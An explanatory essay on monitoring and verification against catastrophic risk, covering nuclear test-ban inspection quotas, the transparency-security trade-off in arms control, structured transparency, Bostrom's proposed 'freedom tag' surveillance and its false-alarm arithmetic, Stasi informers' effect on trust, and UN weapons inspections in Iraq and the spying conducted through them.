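# Monitoring and verification systems against catastrophic risk, and the safeguards that limit their abuse

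## What monitoring for catastrophic risk means and how it can be abused

Monitoring for catastrophic risk means collecting information about what people, firms or states do, to detect preparations for a very large disaster early enough to stop them. Nuclear inspectors do this when they account for uranium, and so do companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA. Researchers have proposed similar monitoring for the chips that train advanced AI systems. Monitoring is usually called surveillance when those being monitored have little say in it.

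Verification is the narrower task of checking whether a party is keeping a specific commitment, such as a promise not to build a certain missile. A verifier starts with a known party and a known promise, and often needs only a yes-or-no answer. Someone looking for an unknown bioterrorist has no known party or promise to check, and has to search among many people who have done nothing wrong.

Monitoring also raises different problems for states, firms and individuals. A state can refuse inspectors, and no higher authority can easily compel it, so its rivals must either win its consent or monitor it from outside. A government can order a firm to keep records and admit inspectors, and the firm's main worry is usually that its trade secrets will reach competitors. Individuals have the least bargaining power and bear most of the false positives, which are alarms raised about someone or something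 innocent.

In a 2018 talk, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, described two ways surveillance could go wrong. Too much may entrench authoritarian rule, while too little may be disastrous if some future technology lets small groups kill on a huge scale. The possibility of such a technology is close to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the vulnerable world hypothesis. Garfinkel said only that such a technology might emerge, without claiming that any particular one would have this property.

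The abuses take four main forms, which overlap:

- Spying: inspectors or analysts use their access to gather secrets that have nothing to do with the danger.
- Function creep: someone uses the system for purposes other than the one that justified it. Staff at the National Security Agency, the American eavesdropping agency, apparently looked up partners and exes often enough to have a word for it, "LoveInt".
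- Targeting of opponents: a government turns the system on its critics and rivals.
- Leaks: the data reach outsiders through theft, carelessness or sale.

### Three inspections or seven

Between 1958 and 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to agree on a ban on all nuclear tests. Distant instruments could detect most explosions in the air, but a small underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, which records ground tremors. Experts from both sides met in Geneva in 1958 and concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton (the force of a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons (Burr and Montford 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). The United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of ambiguous tremors.

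The standard American figure in the early 1960s was twenty visits a year, based on sampling a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about a hundred such tremors a year. If inspectors had picked among them at random, seven visits would have given them a 7 percent chance of reaching the site of a single hidden test, and three visits a 3 percent chance. With five hidden tests, the chances of reaching at least one would have been about 31 and 14 percent. Real inspectors would presumably have done better by picking the most suspicious tremors. But the calculation gives a sense of how little certainty either number of visits could provide, and why American officials talked more about deterring cheats than about catching every one.

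In November 1961 the Soviet Union withdrew its acceptance of on-site inspection, complaining, according to a chronology in TIME, that the West wanted to send in "NATO spies". In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, again offered two or three visits a year, apparently believing that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had proposed between two and four. Kennedy (1963), in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that Dean had mentioned only eight to ten. He also offered to accept any reasonable precaution against spying during the inspectors' journey, as long as they could confirm that they had reached the right place. This was an early form of managed access, which is inspection under agreed limits that protect unrelated secrets. By February 1963 the United States had come down to seven inspections, but the Soviet Union would not accept more than three.

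An article in War on the Rocks, a defence-policy outlet, calls both numbers political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should live with. The American record supports this, and neither number was derived from seismology. Kennedy was willing to consider a quota of six or even five. A *Memorandum of Conversation* published by the State Department's Office of the Historian records the Soviet diplomat Nikolai Fedorenko arguing in January 1963 that if Washington could cut its quota in half, the old quota had no foundation.

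Khrushchev often maintained that more than three inspections would amount to spying, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. His suspicion had some basis. Kennedy promised to keep inspection separate from other intelligence-gathering, but Burr and Montford show that in 1959 his predecessor, Eisenhower, had valued it partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into a closed society. Khrushchev later wrote in his memoirs that he wanted to hide the Soviet Union's relative weakness, which inspectors would have discovered. Even inspectors who were not spying might have noticed it.

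In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even the offer of two or three inspections. The treaty that the three powers signed on 5 August banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It left out underground tests, the only kind for which Washington had insisted on inspectors, and these then became routine. The gap of four inspections was not the only obstacle to a full ban. The two sides had not settled how inspections would work, and the American Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to go on testing and could probably have sunk a comprehensive ban in the Senate. Still, both governments said they wanted a full ban, and the treaty they signed covered only the tests they could check from outside.

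### Why arms control is rare

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that a transparency-security trade-off generally explains the rarity of arms control: access that proves a state's compliance also exposes secrets a rival could exploit. The paper argues that fear of cheating cannot explain the rarity, because a state could always dispel that fear by letting its rival look wherever it liked.

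In their model, state B may try to arm in secret and state A tries to detect it. Each attempt costs B an amount *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, A still detects it with probability τ, the level of monitoring. A deal produces a joint gain *S* over what the two sides would get if it collapsed. When A relies only on its own spies and satellites, a deal that B will keep exists if and only if

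$$\delta\,[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; \delta\lambda\,(W - V) - k$$

where *W* is what B could expect from a conflict once newly armed, *V* is what B gets after the deal breaks down, and δ, which is below 1, discounts the future. The left side is the most that B can stand to lose, multiplied by the chance that its cheating comes to light. The right side is the profit from cheating. Better monitoring raises the left side, so there is some minimum level of monitoring below which no deal holds.

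If A's own means fall short of that minimum, B has to let A in, but there is a maximum level of openness that a deal can survive. Above it, A learns so much about B's forces that it gains more by attacking, or by building up its own arms, than by honouring the deal. A deal with inspections is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. It follows that if inspections revealed nothing of military use, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

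The 1963 treaty fits the pattern, and so do several of Coe and Vaynman's cases. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open dockyards where spies could see them. They failed to limit aircraft and armies. Aviation was dual use, meaning it had both legitimate and destructive uses. A factory for airliners could soon turn out bombers, so a ban would have required inspectors. Britain refused them because they would have seen how little it had in its stores, what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

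Narrower inspections can ease the trade-off. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time to police a ban on intermediate-range missiles, but later concluded that it could not accept its own proposal because Soviet inspectors would have had free access to American plants. The 1987 treaty used narrower inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor was meant to show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of other missiles.

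The arms races in these cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but nobody has measured how much of that spending the trade-off caused. Earlier scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman answer that hawks at home can block a treaty only because the inspections that would satisfy them are too dangerous to accept. That seems right for Britain in 1933 but is less convincing for 1963, when inspections could not have removed all of the Joint Chiefs' reasons to keep testing. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), gives domestic politics a larger role. In the New Books Network's summary of the book, upheavals such as a change of leader can make an agreement possible.

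### Structured transparency

The missile sensor suggests that how much a check reveals depends partly on its design. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, including Garfinkel, 2020) treats this as a general problem. Structured transparency means arranging technology and rules so that a chosen party learns a chosen fact and as little else as possible.

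This is hard to do with ordinary information for three reasons. Whoever receives a copy can usually do what they like with it (the copy problem). Facts often come together, so a driver's licence that proves someone's age also shows their name and address (the bundling problem). A trusted overseer brought in to deal with the first two problems knows even more than the party it oversees and could misuse that knowledge (the recursive oversight problem). In Coe and Vaynman's arms-control example, a neutral monitor could look at everything and report only whether a state was complying, but both sides would have to trust it. American intelligence reportedly penetrated the United Nations teams that had this role in Iraq.

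Trask and colleagues divide the task into five parts. A dog that sniffs luggage for explosives and signals only "explosives" or "none" illustrates all five.

*Input privacy* means that someone can process information without seeing it. For example, a bomb-sniffing dog lets its handler check a suitcase without looking inside. *Output privacy* means that whoever receives the result cannot infer other facts about the input from it. The handler cannot tell from the dog's silence whether the suitcase contains medicines or love letters. If the dog also reacted to cannabis, a bark would be weaker evidence of a bomb and would reveal more about the traveller.

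A search by a sniffer dog has to produce a trustworthy result as well as protect the passenger's privacy. *Input verification* establishes that the information came from the right source. In this case, it confirms that the bag belongs to the passenger and that nobody swapped it before it reached the dog. *Output verification* establishes that the processing was sound. Trainers can test the dog with planted samples, and it is hard for an officer to invent an alarm because the passenger can hear whether the dog barked.

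The fifth part, *flow governance*, concerns who can change the arrangement. Someone could retrain the dog to find cash, or send it only to the bags of one ethnic group. The check would look the same from outside, and the first four protections might all still hold. Function creep usually happens through changes like these, so a sound design requires several parties with different interests to agree before anything changes.

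A real dog also makes mistakes, and when the danger is rare, even a low error rate can lead to many needless searches. If one bag in a million held a bomb and the dog barked at one innocent bag in a hundred, handlers would open about ten thousand innocent bags for every bomb. Garfinkel says that the more accurate the dog is, the less it intrudes.

Cryptography can limit what a search of data reveals, as the dog does for luggage. Garfinkel gives the example of a robber who holds up three banks. Police have traditionally collected the records of every phone near each bank, covering tens of thousands of people, and looked for a number that appears in all three sets. Secure multiparty computation lets several parties compute a joint result while each keeps its own data hidden, so police can obtain only the names that appear in all three sets. Zero-knowledge proofs, a related method, let someone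 prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Trask and colleagues acknowledge that in 2020 the general-purpose software needed for wide use did not yet exist, and they doubt that anyone can ever fully solve the copy problem. The article in War on the Rocks describes another difficulty for agreements between states: a government that hands over harmless-looking data today must consider what a rival with better software may infer from it years later. The tools also work regardless of purpose, so a government could use them to run a flawlessly encrypted search for dissidents.

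### Safeguards, and five questions for every case

Safeguards against abuse fall into four kinds. Technical limits make some misuse impossible or difficult. For example, software can blur faces before anyone watches the footage. It can also prevent mass searches by answering only a fixed number of queries, which *Security without Dystopia* calls a "query budget". These limits bind even a dishonest operator, but only until someone with the authority orders a new version. Access rules determine who may look at what, and for how long. They can require a warrant, set a time window, or require two people with separate keys to grant permission. Unless a technical lock enforces them, these rules restrain only people who respect them or expect to get caught.

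Transparency to the public means publishing what a system looks for, how often it errs and how many people it has affected. Governments object that people who know the rules can evade them, which is sometimes true. Garfinkel cites 2016 work by Joshua Kroll as a partial solution, in which an agency can prove to the public that it is still following an approved procedure without disclosing the details. Institutional checks are the courts, legislatures and auditors that can punish misuse or shut a program down. These checks face the recursive oversight problem, because giving an auditor full access to information adds another person who can leak it.

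Monitoring systems differ a great deal in which of these they have, and five questions bring the differences out.

1. What does the system observe? A handler who opens the bag sees everything in it, and a dog picks up one smell.
2. Who learns what? The answer should include whatever the recipient can infer later by combining the result with other data.
3. Who can change what the system searches for, and would anyone outside notice?
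4. What follows misuse? Someone has to be able to discover it, and then to impose a penalty or stop the program.
5. What does the system miss? Seismographs miss the smallest explosions, and a dog trained on explosives will walk past a vial of smallpox.

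## Bostrom's proposal to monitor everyone

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers monitoring everyone all the time to catch dangers that a narrow search would miss. He proposes this only conditionally, arguing that if future technology makes mass killing easy enough, nothing much weaker would give general protection.

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey balls are moderately harmful or mix harm with benefit. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it cannot un-invent a technology.

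Bostrom's main example is a thought experiment called "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Real bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to make. Bostrom supposes instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

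Bostrom then considers how governments could respond. Szilard cannot easily persuade his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them the secret. If the United States closes its physics departments, the dismissed physicists will wonder why, and some will guess correctly. Scientists abroad will discover the method anyway. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, governments manage to ban glass and confiscate batteries after a few cities have been destroyed. Pieces of glass would still lie around for a long time, and enforcing the ban would take paid informers, police raids on homes and continuous digital monitoring.

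The vulnerable world hypothesis generalises the example. It holds that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three parts:

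1. Limited capacity for preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even where more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes the act.
2. Limited capacity for global governance. No reliable mechanism gets states to cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
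3. Diverse motivations. Many people and states pursue money, power or status, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Easy nukes is one of four kinds of vulnerability in the paper. In the other three, powerful states have strong incentives to use a devastating weapon, many people each do slight damage that adds up, or a technology causes a disaster by accident. Monitoring individuals matters most for easy nukes and similar cases. It does little to stop two governments from attacking each other, and Bostrom thinks stronger domestic control could just as well make that danger worse.

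Bostrom considers four ways to prevent a catastrophe caused by new technology. The first, stopping technological development altogether, would mean ending almost all inventive activity everywhere. He regards that as a catastrophe in its own right, though he favours holding back a few dangerous lines of work, such as enriching uranium with lasers. The second, changing people's motives, would have to work on nearly everyone, because in the worst cases a single person could cause the catastrophe. The other two are better policing within states and stronger governance between them, and some dangers would require both. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a state that declined to monitor its citizens would put all the others at risk.

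Bostrom treats the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. He says almost nothing about the downsides of mass monitoring because he thinks people already know them well, and he warns readers not to infer from this that the downsides are minor. He concludes that the hypothesis is one additional reason for stronger policing and governance, with a weight roughly proportional to the probability that it is true, but he doesn't say whether they would be good on balance. He suggests that anyone who acted on the worry might sensibly start with partial measures, such as tracking key biological equipment and checking the backgrounds of staff in certain laboratories.

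### The freedom tag

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what intensive monitoring might look like. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that face in several directions. He chose the tag's Orwellian name as a reminder of all the ways a government could use such a system.

The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound. Software classifies what the wearer is doing, using hand movements, nearby objects and other clues. If something looks suspicious, the software relays the feed to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can talk to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Wearers who carry on after repeated warnings may be arrested. People are allowed to take the tag off only in places with adequate sensors of their own, which include most indoor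 spaces and motor vehicles.

To protect privacy, software in Bostrom's proposal blurs intimate body parts and can remove faces and name tags until they are needed for an investigation. Software and human overseers also watch the officers for signs of abuse. The filtering limits what an officer sees, but the tag still collects nearly everything. Bostrom notes that the authorities would not need to break encryption, because they could see what people type and what is on their screens. Whoever controlled the software could also set it to look for something else, a weakness that Trask and colleagues' flow governance is meant to address.

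Bostrom says that if monitoring one person cost about $140 a year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 percent of global output. For 8 billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. The $140 is a price at which the system would become affordable, and he does not derive it from the cost of cameras, data storage or officers' salaries. He adds that at this price the system would plausibly save money overall, because it could nearly eliminate many forms of crime and reduce spending on police, courts and prisons.

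That saving is hard to reconcile with his main argument. Bostrom says that the hypothesis supports only the ability to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly disapproves of, and the creation of institutions that can prevent civilisational disasters. But the system pays for itself only if the police use it against ordinary crime, so its budget would depend on function creep from the start.

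### Eight million false alarms

Bostrom gives no error rates for the tag, so the figures below are purely an illustration. Suppose that 8 billion people wear tags and 100 of them are plotting mass murder. The system detects 99.9 percent of plotters (its sensitivity), and in the course of a year it raises a false alarm about 0.1 percent of innocent people. Then

$$\text{true alarms} = 0.999 \times 100 \approx 100$$

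$$\text{false alarms} = 0.001 \times (8{,}000{,}000{,}000 - 100) \approx 8{,}000{,}000$$

The system's software wrongly flags an innocent person once per thousand years of watching them, yet it still produces roughly 22,000 false alarms a day. Only about one alarm in 80,000 concerns a real plotter. Catching every plotter would hardly change that ratio, since nearly all the alarms come from innocent people, who vastly outnumber plotters.

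The ratio of false alarms to true ones depends on the number of plotters. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would be willing to destroy a city and could not be deterred. That would mean at least 8,000 people worldwide, and about a thousand false alarms for each true one. He predicts that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every plotter. With only 100 plotters, the false-positive rate would have to be 800 times lower than in the example to reach even a hundred to one.

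A second stage of review can reduce the number of innocent people the police contact. In a footnote, Bostrom suggests that the software could send an anonymised video to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and that the authorities would receive the identifiable version only if at least ten of them found it worth investigating. If each citizen independently had a 5 percent chance of finding an innocent clip suspicious, fewer than 3 percent of the 8 million false alarms a year would get through, or about 225,000. If the chance were 10 percent, more than half would. Innocent people whose work or hobbies look odd, such as amateur chemists, might well alarm both the software and the citizens. The review would also intrude on innocent people, because citizens would view clips of their lives 800 million times a year.

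Narrower targeting has a larger effect. Bostrom mentions a version in which only "individuals of heightened concern" wear tags. If a list of one million people somehow included 90 of the 100 plotters, the same software would produce about a thousand false alarms.

| Illustrative arrangement | People wearing tags | Innocent people referred to the authorities each year | Plotters referred |
|---|---|---|---|
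| Software alone | 8 billion | about 8 million | about 100 |
| Software, then 100 citizens (5 percent suspicion; all real plotters pass) | 8 billion | about 225,000 | about 100 |
| Software alone, list containing 90 plotters | 1 million | about 1,000 | about 90 |

The difficulty is that ten plotters are not on the list, and any one of them may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Deciding who belongs on it also probably requires information about everyone else, and a government could fill it with its critics. Lists of people who handle particular materials or work in particular laboratories are easier to justify because they are based on access. They help only while the dangerous technology still requires something scarce, which by assumption is no longer true in the easy nukes case.

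### Objections and replies

Few people want a global catastrophe. A group that threatens one for a political purpose may settle for less, and people who want destruction for its own sake are rare and perhaps not very competent. Bostrom points out, however, that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons. He also argues that halving the number of people who want a catastrophe might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 percent.

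This follows from uncertainty about how destructive the technology would be. Suppose devastation could require anywhere from one to a million willing users, a range of six powers of ten, with one to ten as likely as ten to a hundred, and so on. Halving the number of people who are willing reduces it by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3 of a power of ten, so the chance that there are enough of them falls by 0.3/6, or about 5 percentage points. With a range of only three powers of ten, the chance falls by about 10 points.

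The calculation assumes that the black ball exists. Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda never killed on anything like this scale, which is at least weak evidence that intent is not enough with present technology. Nobody knows whether a far easier method remains to be discovered, and how much this evidence counts against the hypothesis depends on that.

It is also hard to see how such a system could be brought under democratic control. Each person would bear its burdens every day, in return for protection against an event that might well not happen in their lifetime. Every country would have to take part, including those whose constitutions protect privacy. Bostrom describes a state that refused, in a world where one attacker could kill billions, as a "delinquent member of the international community". In theory, it would be enough for his purposes if one superpower could impose a scheme on everyone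 else in an emergency. He expects people to consent more readily once they have seen a disaster, but they would then be unlikely to bargain hard over safeguards.

Bostrom himself raises the most serious objection, totalitarian lock-in, in which a government uses the system to detect all opposition and so becomes impossible to remove. He warns that such tools could protect despots from rebellion, and that political progress might stop for good if a harmful ideology captured a world government. Civilisation might eventually recover from a disaster that killed 15 percent of people, Bostrom's threshold, but a regime of this kind could last indefinitely.

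Bostrom replies that a government could build the system in advance and leave most of its powers unused until a danger appeared. Starting only after a warning could be too late, because the system would take years to build and the warning might come only hours or days ahead. He accepts that this amounts to "turnkey totalitarianism" and carries a risk even if nobody intends to turn the key. Structured transparency could reduce that risk, for example by requiring several independent parties to agree before the system operates. A careful project begun in calm times might also prevent a more dangerous one begun in a panic. He adds that the protection might be worth it even if the risk of totalitarianism rose on balance.

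The claim about calm times is the weakest of these. It holds only if the early project replaces the later one, but the early project could just as easily supply the later one with cameras, software and trained staff. Bostrom concedes in a note that even a system that stayed uncorrupted might inspire other systems that lack the same democratic safeguards.

One compromise is to build a system that ignores everything except the most serious threats. Leong (2020), in *Is some kind of minimally-invasive mass surveillance required for catastrophic risk prevention?*, suggests that sufficiently advanced technology might prevent any human from seeing the information unless the system detected such a threat. In the discussion, a student of information science objected that governments would lobby to include conventional terrorism, and that the system would soon become an ordinary mass surveillance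 programme. People might also distrust the system, however good its guarantees, and become more timid.

The student preferred targeted record-keeping, like the sales records that American gun dealers must keep for at least 20 years. Synthetic biology companies could keep similar records. The reply was that such measures work tolerably for guns but would probably fail once one person could kill tens of thousands or millions. Both sides may be right about different stages of a technology. Sales records are useful while an attacker has to buy something from a small number of suppliers. The student conceded that they would work less well for cyber weapons, which someone can write on any computer.

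### What Stasi informers did to trust

Bostrom suggests that mass monitoring might lead people to trust each other more, since crime would fall. However, *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) examines the lasting effects of informers for the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, and provides evidence that surveillance reduces trust.

The Stasi may have sent more informers to areas that were already restless or poor, so a simple comparison of places with many informers and places with few would have been misleading. The study therefore combined two methods, which rely on regional differences in the number of spies and on administrative features of the system. A border discontinuity design compares neighbouring places on either side of an administrative boundary, since these should be alike in most respects apart from the density of spying. An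 instrumental variable strategy uses only differences in spying that come from a source unrelated to local conditions.

Lichter and colleagues found that denser spying led to persistently lower trust in other people and in institutions after German reunification in 1990. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2016), an earlier version of the study, used the number of informers in each county in the 1980s. It found that more intense surveillance also led to less social activity, and to lower self-employment, higher unemployment and more people moving away throughout the 1990s and 2000s.

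The study compares more and less spying within one dictatorship, so it cannot measure the total harm of living under the Stasi. Its results also do not transfer neatly to a freedom tag, because the Stasi's informers were people. Someone who learns that an acquaintance was reporting on them has an obvious reason to trust acquaintances less. A machine might do less of this damage, or it might do more because nobody could get away from it. The persistence of the effects is harder to dismiss. They outlasted the Stasi by well over a decade, so a government that dismantled its monitoring system once the danger had passed could not count on undoing the harm.

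### Provably beneficial surveillance

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, takes the hypothesis seriously but is extremely reluctant to accept Bostrom's panopticon. He asks whether anyone could design surveillance that increases liberty, and remarks that some people are too opposed to the idea to consider it even as a hypothetical.

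He begins by noting that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about the typical citizen, yet he is surprised by how little harm Apple, Google, Microsoft and the National Security Agency seem to have done to individuals. He acknowledges that abuses happen and does not hold these organisations up as models. Part of the explanation is surely that Apple, as he says, has no power of life and death over him. The same data would be more dangerous in the hands of an organisation that could imprison people, so the apparent lack of harm from a phone company is weak evidence about how a government would behave.

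Nielsen calls his alternative "provably beneficial surveillance". To count as beneficial, a system must be able to detect and suppress catastrophic risks while preserving freedom of action, many kinds of privacy and the ability to develop most science and technology. He would like people's liberties to remain at least as good as they are today. "Provable" means that the system comes with very strong guarantees, based on mathematics where it applies and on strong practical safeguards elsewhere, since no mathematical proof can cover everything that happens in the real world.

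Bostrom offered the idea partly in response to calls for provably safe AI, which he thinks would work only if good actors built the most powerful systems. He argues that surveillance is more naturally a monopoly than computing is, and better suited to prevention. A monopoly on surveillance would help stop catastrophes, but it is also what makes lock-in possible.

Nielsen is optimistic because people have tried so little. Most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight in their design or operation. They rarely divide the work among parties with different motives, and they often face no effective competition. Nielsen sees obvious room for improvement in all these areas. He mentions the messaging app Signal as an example of what can happen when the people in charge of a system put its users first.

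In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) explains why he wants technology or the laws of nature, rather than a trusted authority, to enforce the limits on surveillance. Surveillance has been important to fire, aviation and nuclear safety, but it gives those who watch power over those they watch. If people's rights depend on a trusted authority, that authority is a single point of failure, and Nielsen calls such an arrangement "a recipe for authoritarianism". Bostrom also hopes that cryptography and shared control could make a surveillance system resistant to abuse, but he presents them as ways to make a very intrusive system less risky, whereas Nielsen treats strong guarantees as a condition for accepting a system at all.

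Nielsen asks whether this is possible and answers, "Not with current understanding." He does see promising pieces of a solution, such as encrypted screening of DNA orders and physical zero-knowledge proofs for nuclear inspections. Both start from a fairly exact question, such as whether an order matches a known dangerous sequence, so it is at least clear what a guarantee would have to cover. Nobody has a comparably exact definition of the suspicious behaviour that cameras worn around the neck would be used to detect.

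## Weapons inspectors in Iraq

The UN inspectors sent to Iraq in 1991 had a fairly exact list of what to look for. After an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, Security Council resolution 687 required Iraq to give up all its chemical and biological weapons and every ballistic missile with a range above 150 kilometres, along with related stocks, parts and factories. The Council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to verify this and left the nuclear programme to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, called UNSCOM the most intrusive verification regime ever devised.

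Iraq was supposed to disclose everything. UNSCOM would then check the disclosure and supervise the destruction of the weapons. Many people at the UN expected this to take about a year. According to UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a review by the body that later replaced UNSCOM, inspectors were allowed to go anywhere at any time and inspect anything they considered relevant. But their mandate also required them to respect Iraq's sovereignty. Iraq contested visits to military and intelligence buildings and shut inspectors out of certain presidential sites.

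### What Iraq declared and what it hid

According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008), Iraq declared 48 operational missiles and retained 85, and it declared none of its biological weapons. In March 1992 it admitted that it had kept some banned weapons, but claimed to have secretly destroyed them the previous summer.

The secret destruction caused trouble for the next decade because of how UNSCOM kept its accounts. For each type of weapon, inspectors tried to draw up a material balance, which in simplified form is

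$$\text{unaccounted for} = \text{made or imported} - \text{used} - \text{verifiably destroyed}$$

A warhead was unaccounted for whether Iraq had hidden it or Iraqi soldiers had blown it up without witnesses or records. The other figures were uncertain too. UNSCOM acknowledged in a report attached to Türk and van Walsum's *Letter dated 27 January 1999* that it often had to start from the totals Iraq declared. In July 1998 inspectors found a document indicating that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared, which potentially added that many to the number unaccounted for. Iraqi officials took the document from the chief inspector and did not return it.

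Old weapons could still be dangerous. Iraq said it had lost 550 artillery shells filled with mustard, a blistering agent, and that their contents would have decayed long ago. In 1998, inspectors tested a dozen mustard shells from a former storage site and found that the agent was still 94 to 97 percent pure.

### How the inspectors worked

UNSCOM used most of its methods to investigate VX, a nerve agent. In 1991 Iraq admitted only to laboratory research. Purchase records showed that Iraq had acquired large quantities of the chemicals needed to make VX, and former suppliers helped confirm this. Inspectors found some records in document searches, identified gaps in Iraq's account by interviewing its scientists, and learned from defectors about efforts to put VX into weapons. In 1996 Iraq declared that it had made 3.9 tonnes of VX, according to UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned* (2005).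 It still denied loading any into weapons, but laboratories later found breakdown products of VX on fragments of missile warheads.

Every method had weaknesses. Documents are easy to burn or forge, and inspectors received some forgeries. Samples gave strong evidence when they tested positive, but a negative result might just mean that someone had cleaned the site well. Laboratories in 1991 could not properly analyse biological samples that contained disinfectant. Technicians who tested the same samples years later found the strain of anthrax that Iraq had used in its weapons programme. UNMOVIC later made it a rule to send samples to at least two laboratories and, where possible, to give Iraq a portion, which made the results harder to dispute.

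Cameras monitored equipment that Iraq could have used to make weapons. Sunlight blinded some of them, dust covered the lenses, and the power supply was unreliable. Iraqi staff often avoided using machines that were on camera, which presumably kept those machines out of weapons production. The cameras also sometimes helped inspectors see whether a site was preparing for their visit.

UNSCOM relied on satellite pictures from governments and aerial pictures from its own helicopters and an American U-2 spy plane painted in UN colours. From 1996 it also tracked imports. Both Iraq and its suppliers had to report sales of dual-use equipment, so inspectors could compare the reports and check the goods on arrival and again in the factory. Iraq welcomed this system, which allowed it to buy equipment for legitimate purposes.

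About 100 experts from 23 countries oversaw the destruction of more than 480,000 litres of chemical agents and over 28,000 chemical munitions in a two-year operation, according to vLex's *Nearly half a million liters of chemical warfare agents destroyed*. The IAEA removed all known material that Iraq could have used in a nuclear weapon. The Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, describes the IAEA's picture of Iraq's nuclear programme as relatively complete.

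### The biological programme and the 1995 defection

UNSCOM did much worse at first with biological weapons. Iraq denied having had a biological weapons programme, so it declared nothing for inspectors to count or destroy, and UNSCOM put most of its resources into missiles and chemical weapons. Inspectors still collected enough evidence to put Iraq under pressure, and in July 1995 it admitted producing biological agents but still denied putting them into weapons.

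In August 1995 Lieutenant General Hussein Kamel, who ran Iraq's military industries and was President Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, defected to Jordan. Iraq then handed over a large cache of documents and admitted much more, including that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. About 30 facilities had taken part in the programme. UNSCOM concluded that Iraq had "very substantially misled" it for four years and had to revise favourable conclusions it had already reported to the Security Council. It also believed that Iraq had released only selected categories of documents.

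The defection is evidence against relying on access alone. Inspectors with an almost unlimited right of entry had failed to uncover the full programme, and much of the truth came out because the defector fell out with his family's regime. But the inspectors had already forced the first admission, and they could check the new claims against their files.

After 1995 the inspectors stopped taking Iraq's declarations at face value and did more investigating of their own. Iraq increasingly had to prove that it had nothing left, which UNMOVIC calls a "mission impossible" in many cases. Because Iraq had lied for years, it could do little to convince anyone when it told the truth.

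### Spying through the inspections

UNSCOM began without a budget and depended on governments for staff, vehicles, aircraft and intelligence. Iraq complained repeatedly that the inspectors cared more about gathering intelligence than about disarmament, and at one point banned American inspectors. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that the complaint was at least partly justified.

*U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reported that the United States had listened intermittently for nearly three years to the coded radio traffic of Saddam's closest security forces. In 1996 and 1997 inspectors carried commercial receivers into Iraq, and couriers took the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for analysis. The inspectors wanted to learn how Iraq was hiding its weapons, but the conversations would also have been useful to a government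 that wanted to overthrow Saddam.

In 1998 UNSCOM used an American device that sent intercepted messages by satellite to the National Security Agency. The agency then passed some of the material back, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Irish Times' *UN must `act firmly' on US spy charges*. Inspectors had previously carried the recordings out themselves, but now they received only what the agency chose to share.

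A more serious allegation followed in March. Gellman (1999) reported that American intelligence had put agents and equipment into UN teams for three years to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military, without UNSCOM's knowledge. American technicians had hidden antennas in equipment they installed and operated in Iraq, and used them to intercept microwave messages between commanders and their units. The Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* notes that, unlike the eavesdropping Washington had already admitted, this operation was unknown to UNSCOM and was designed to collect information unrelated to the banned weapons.

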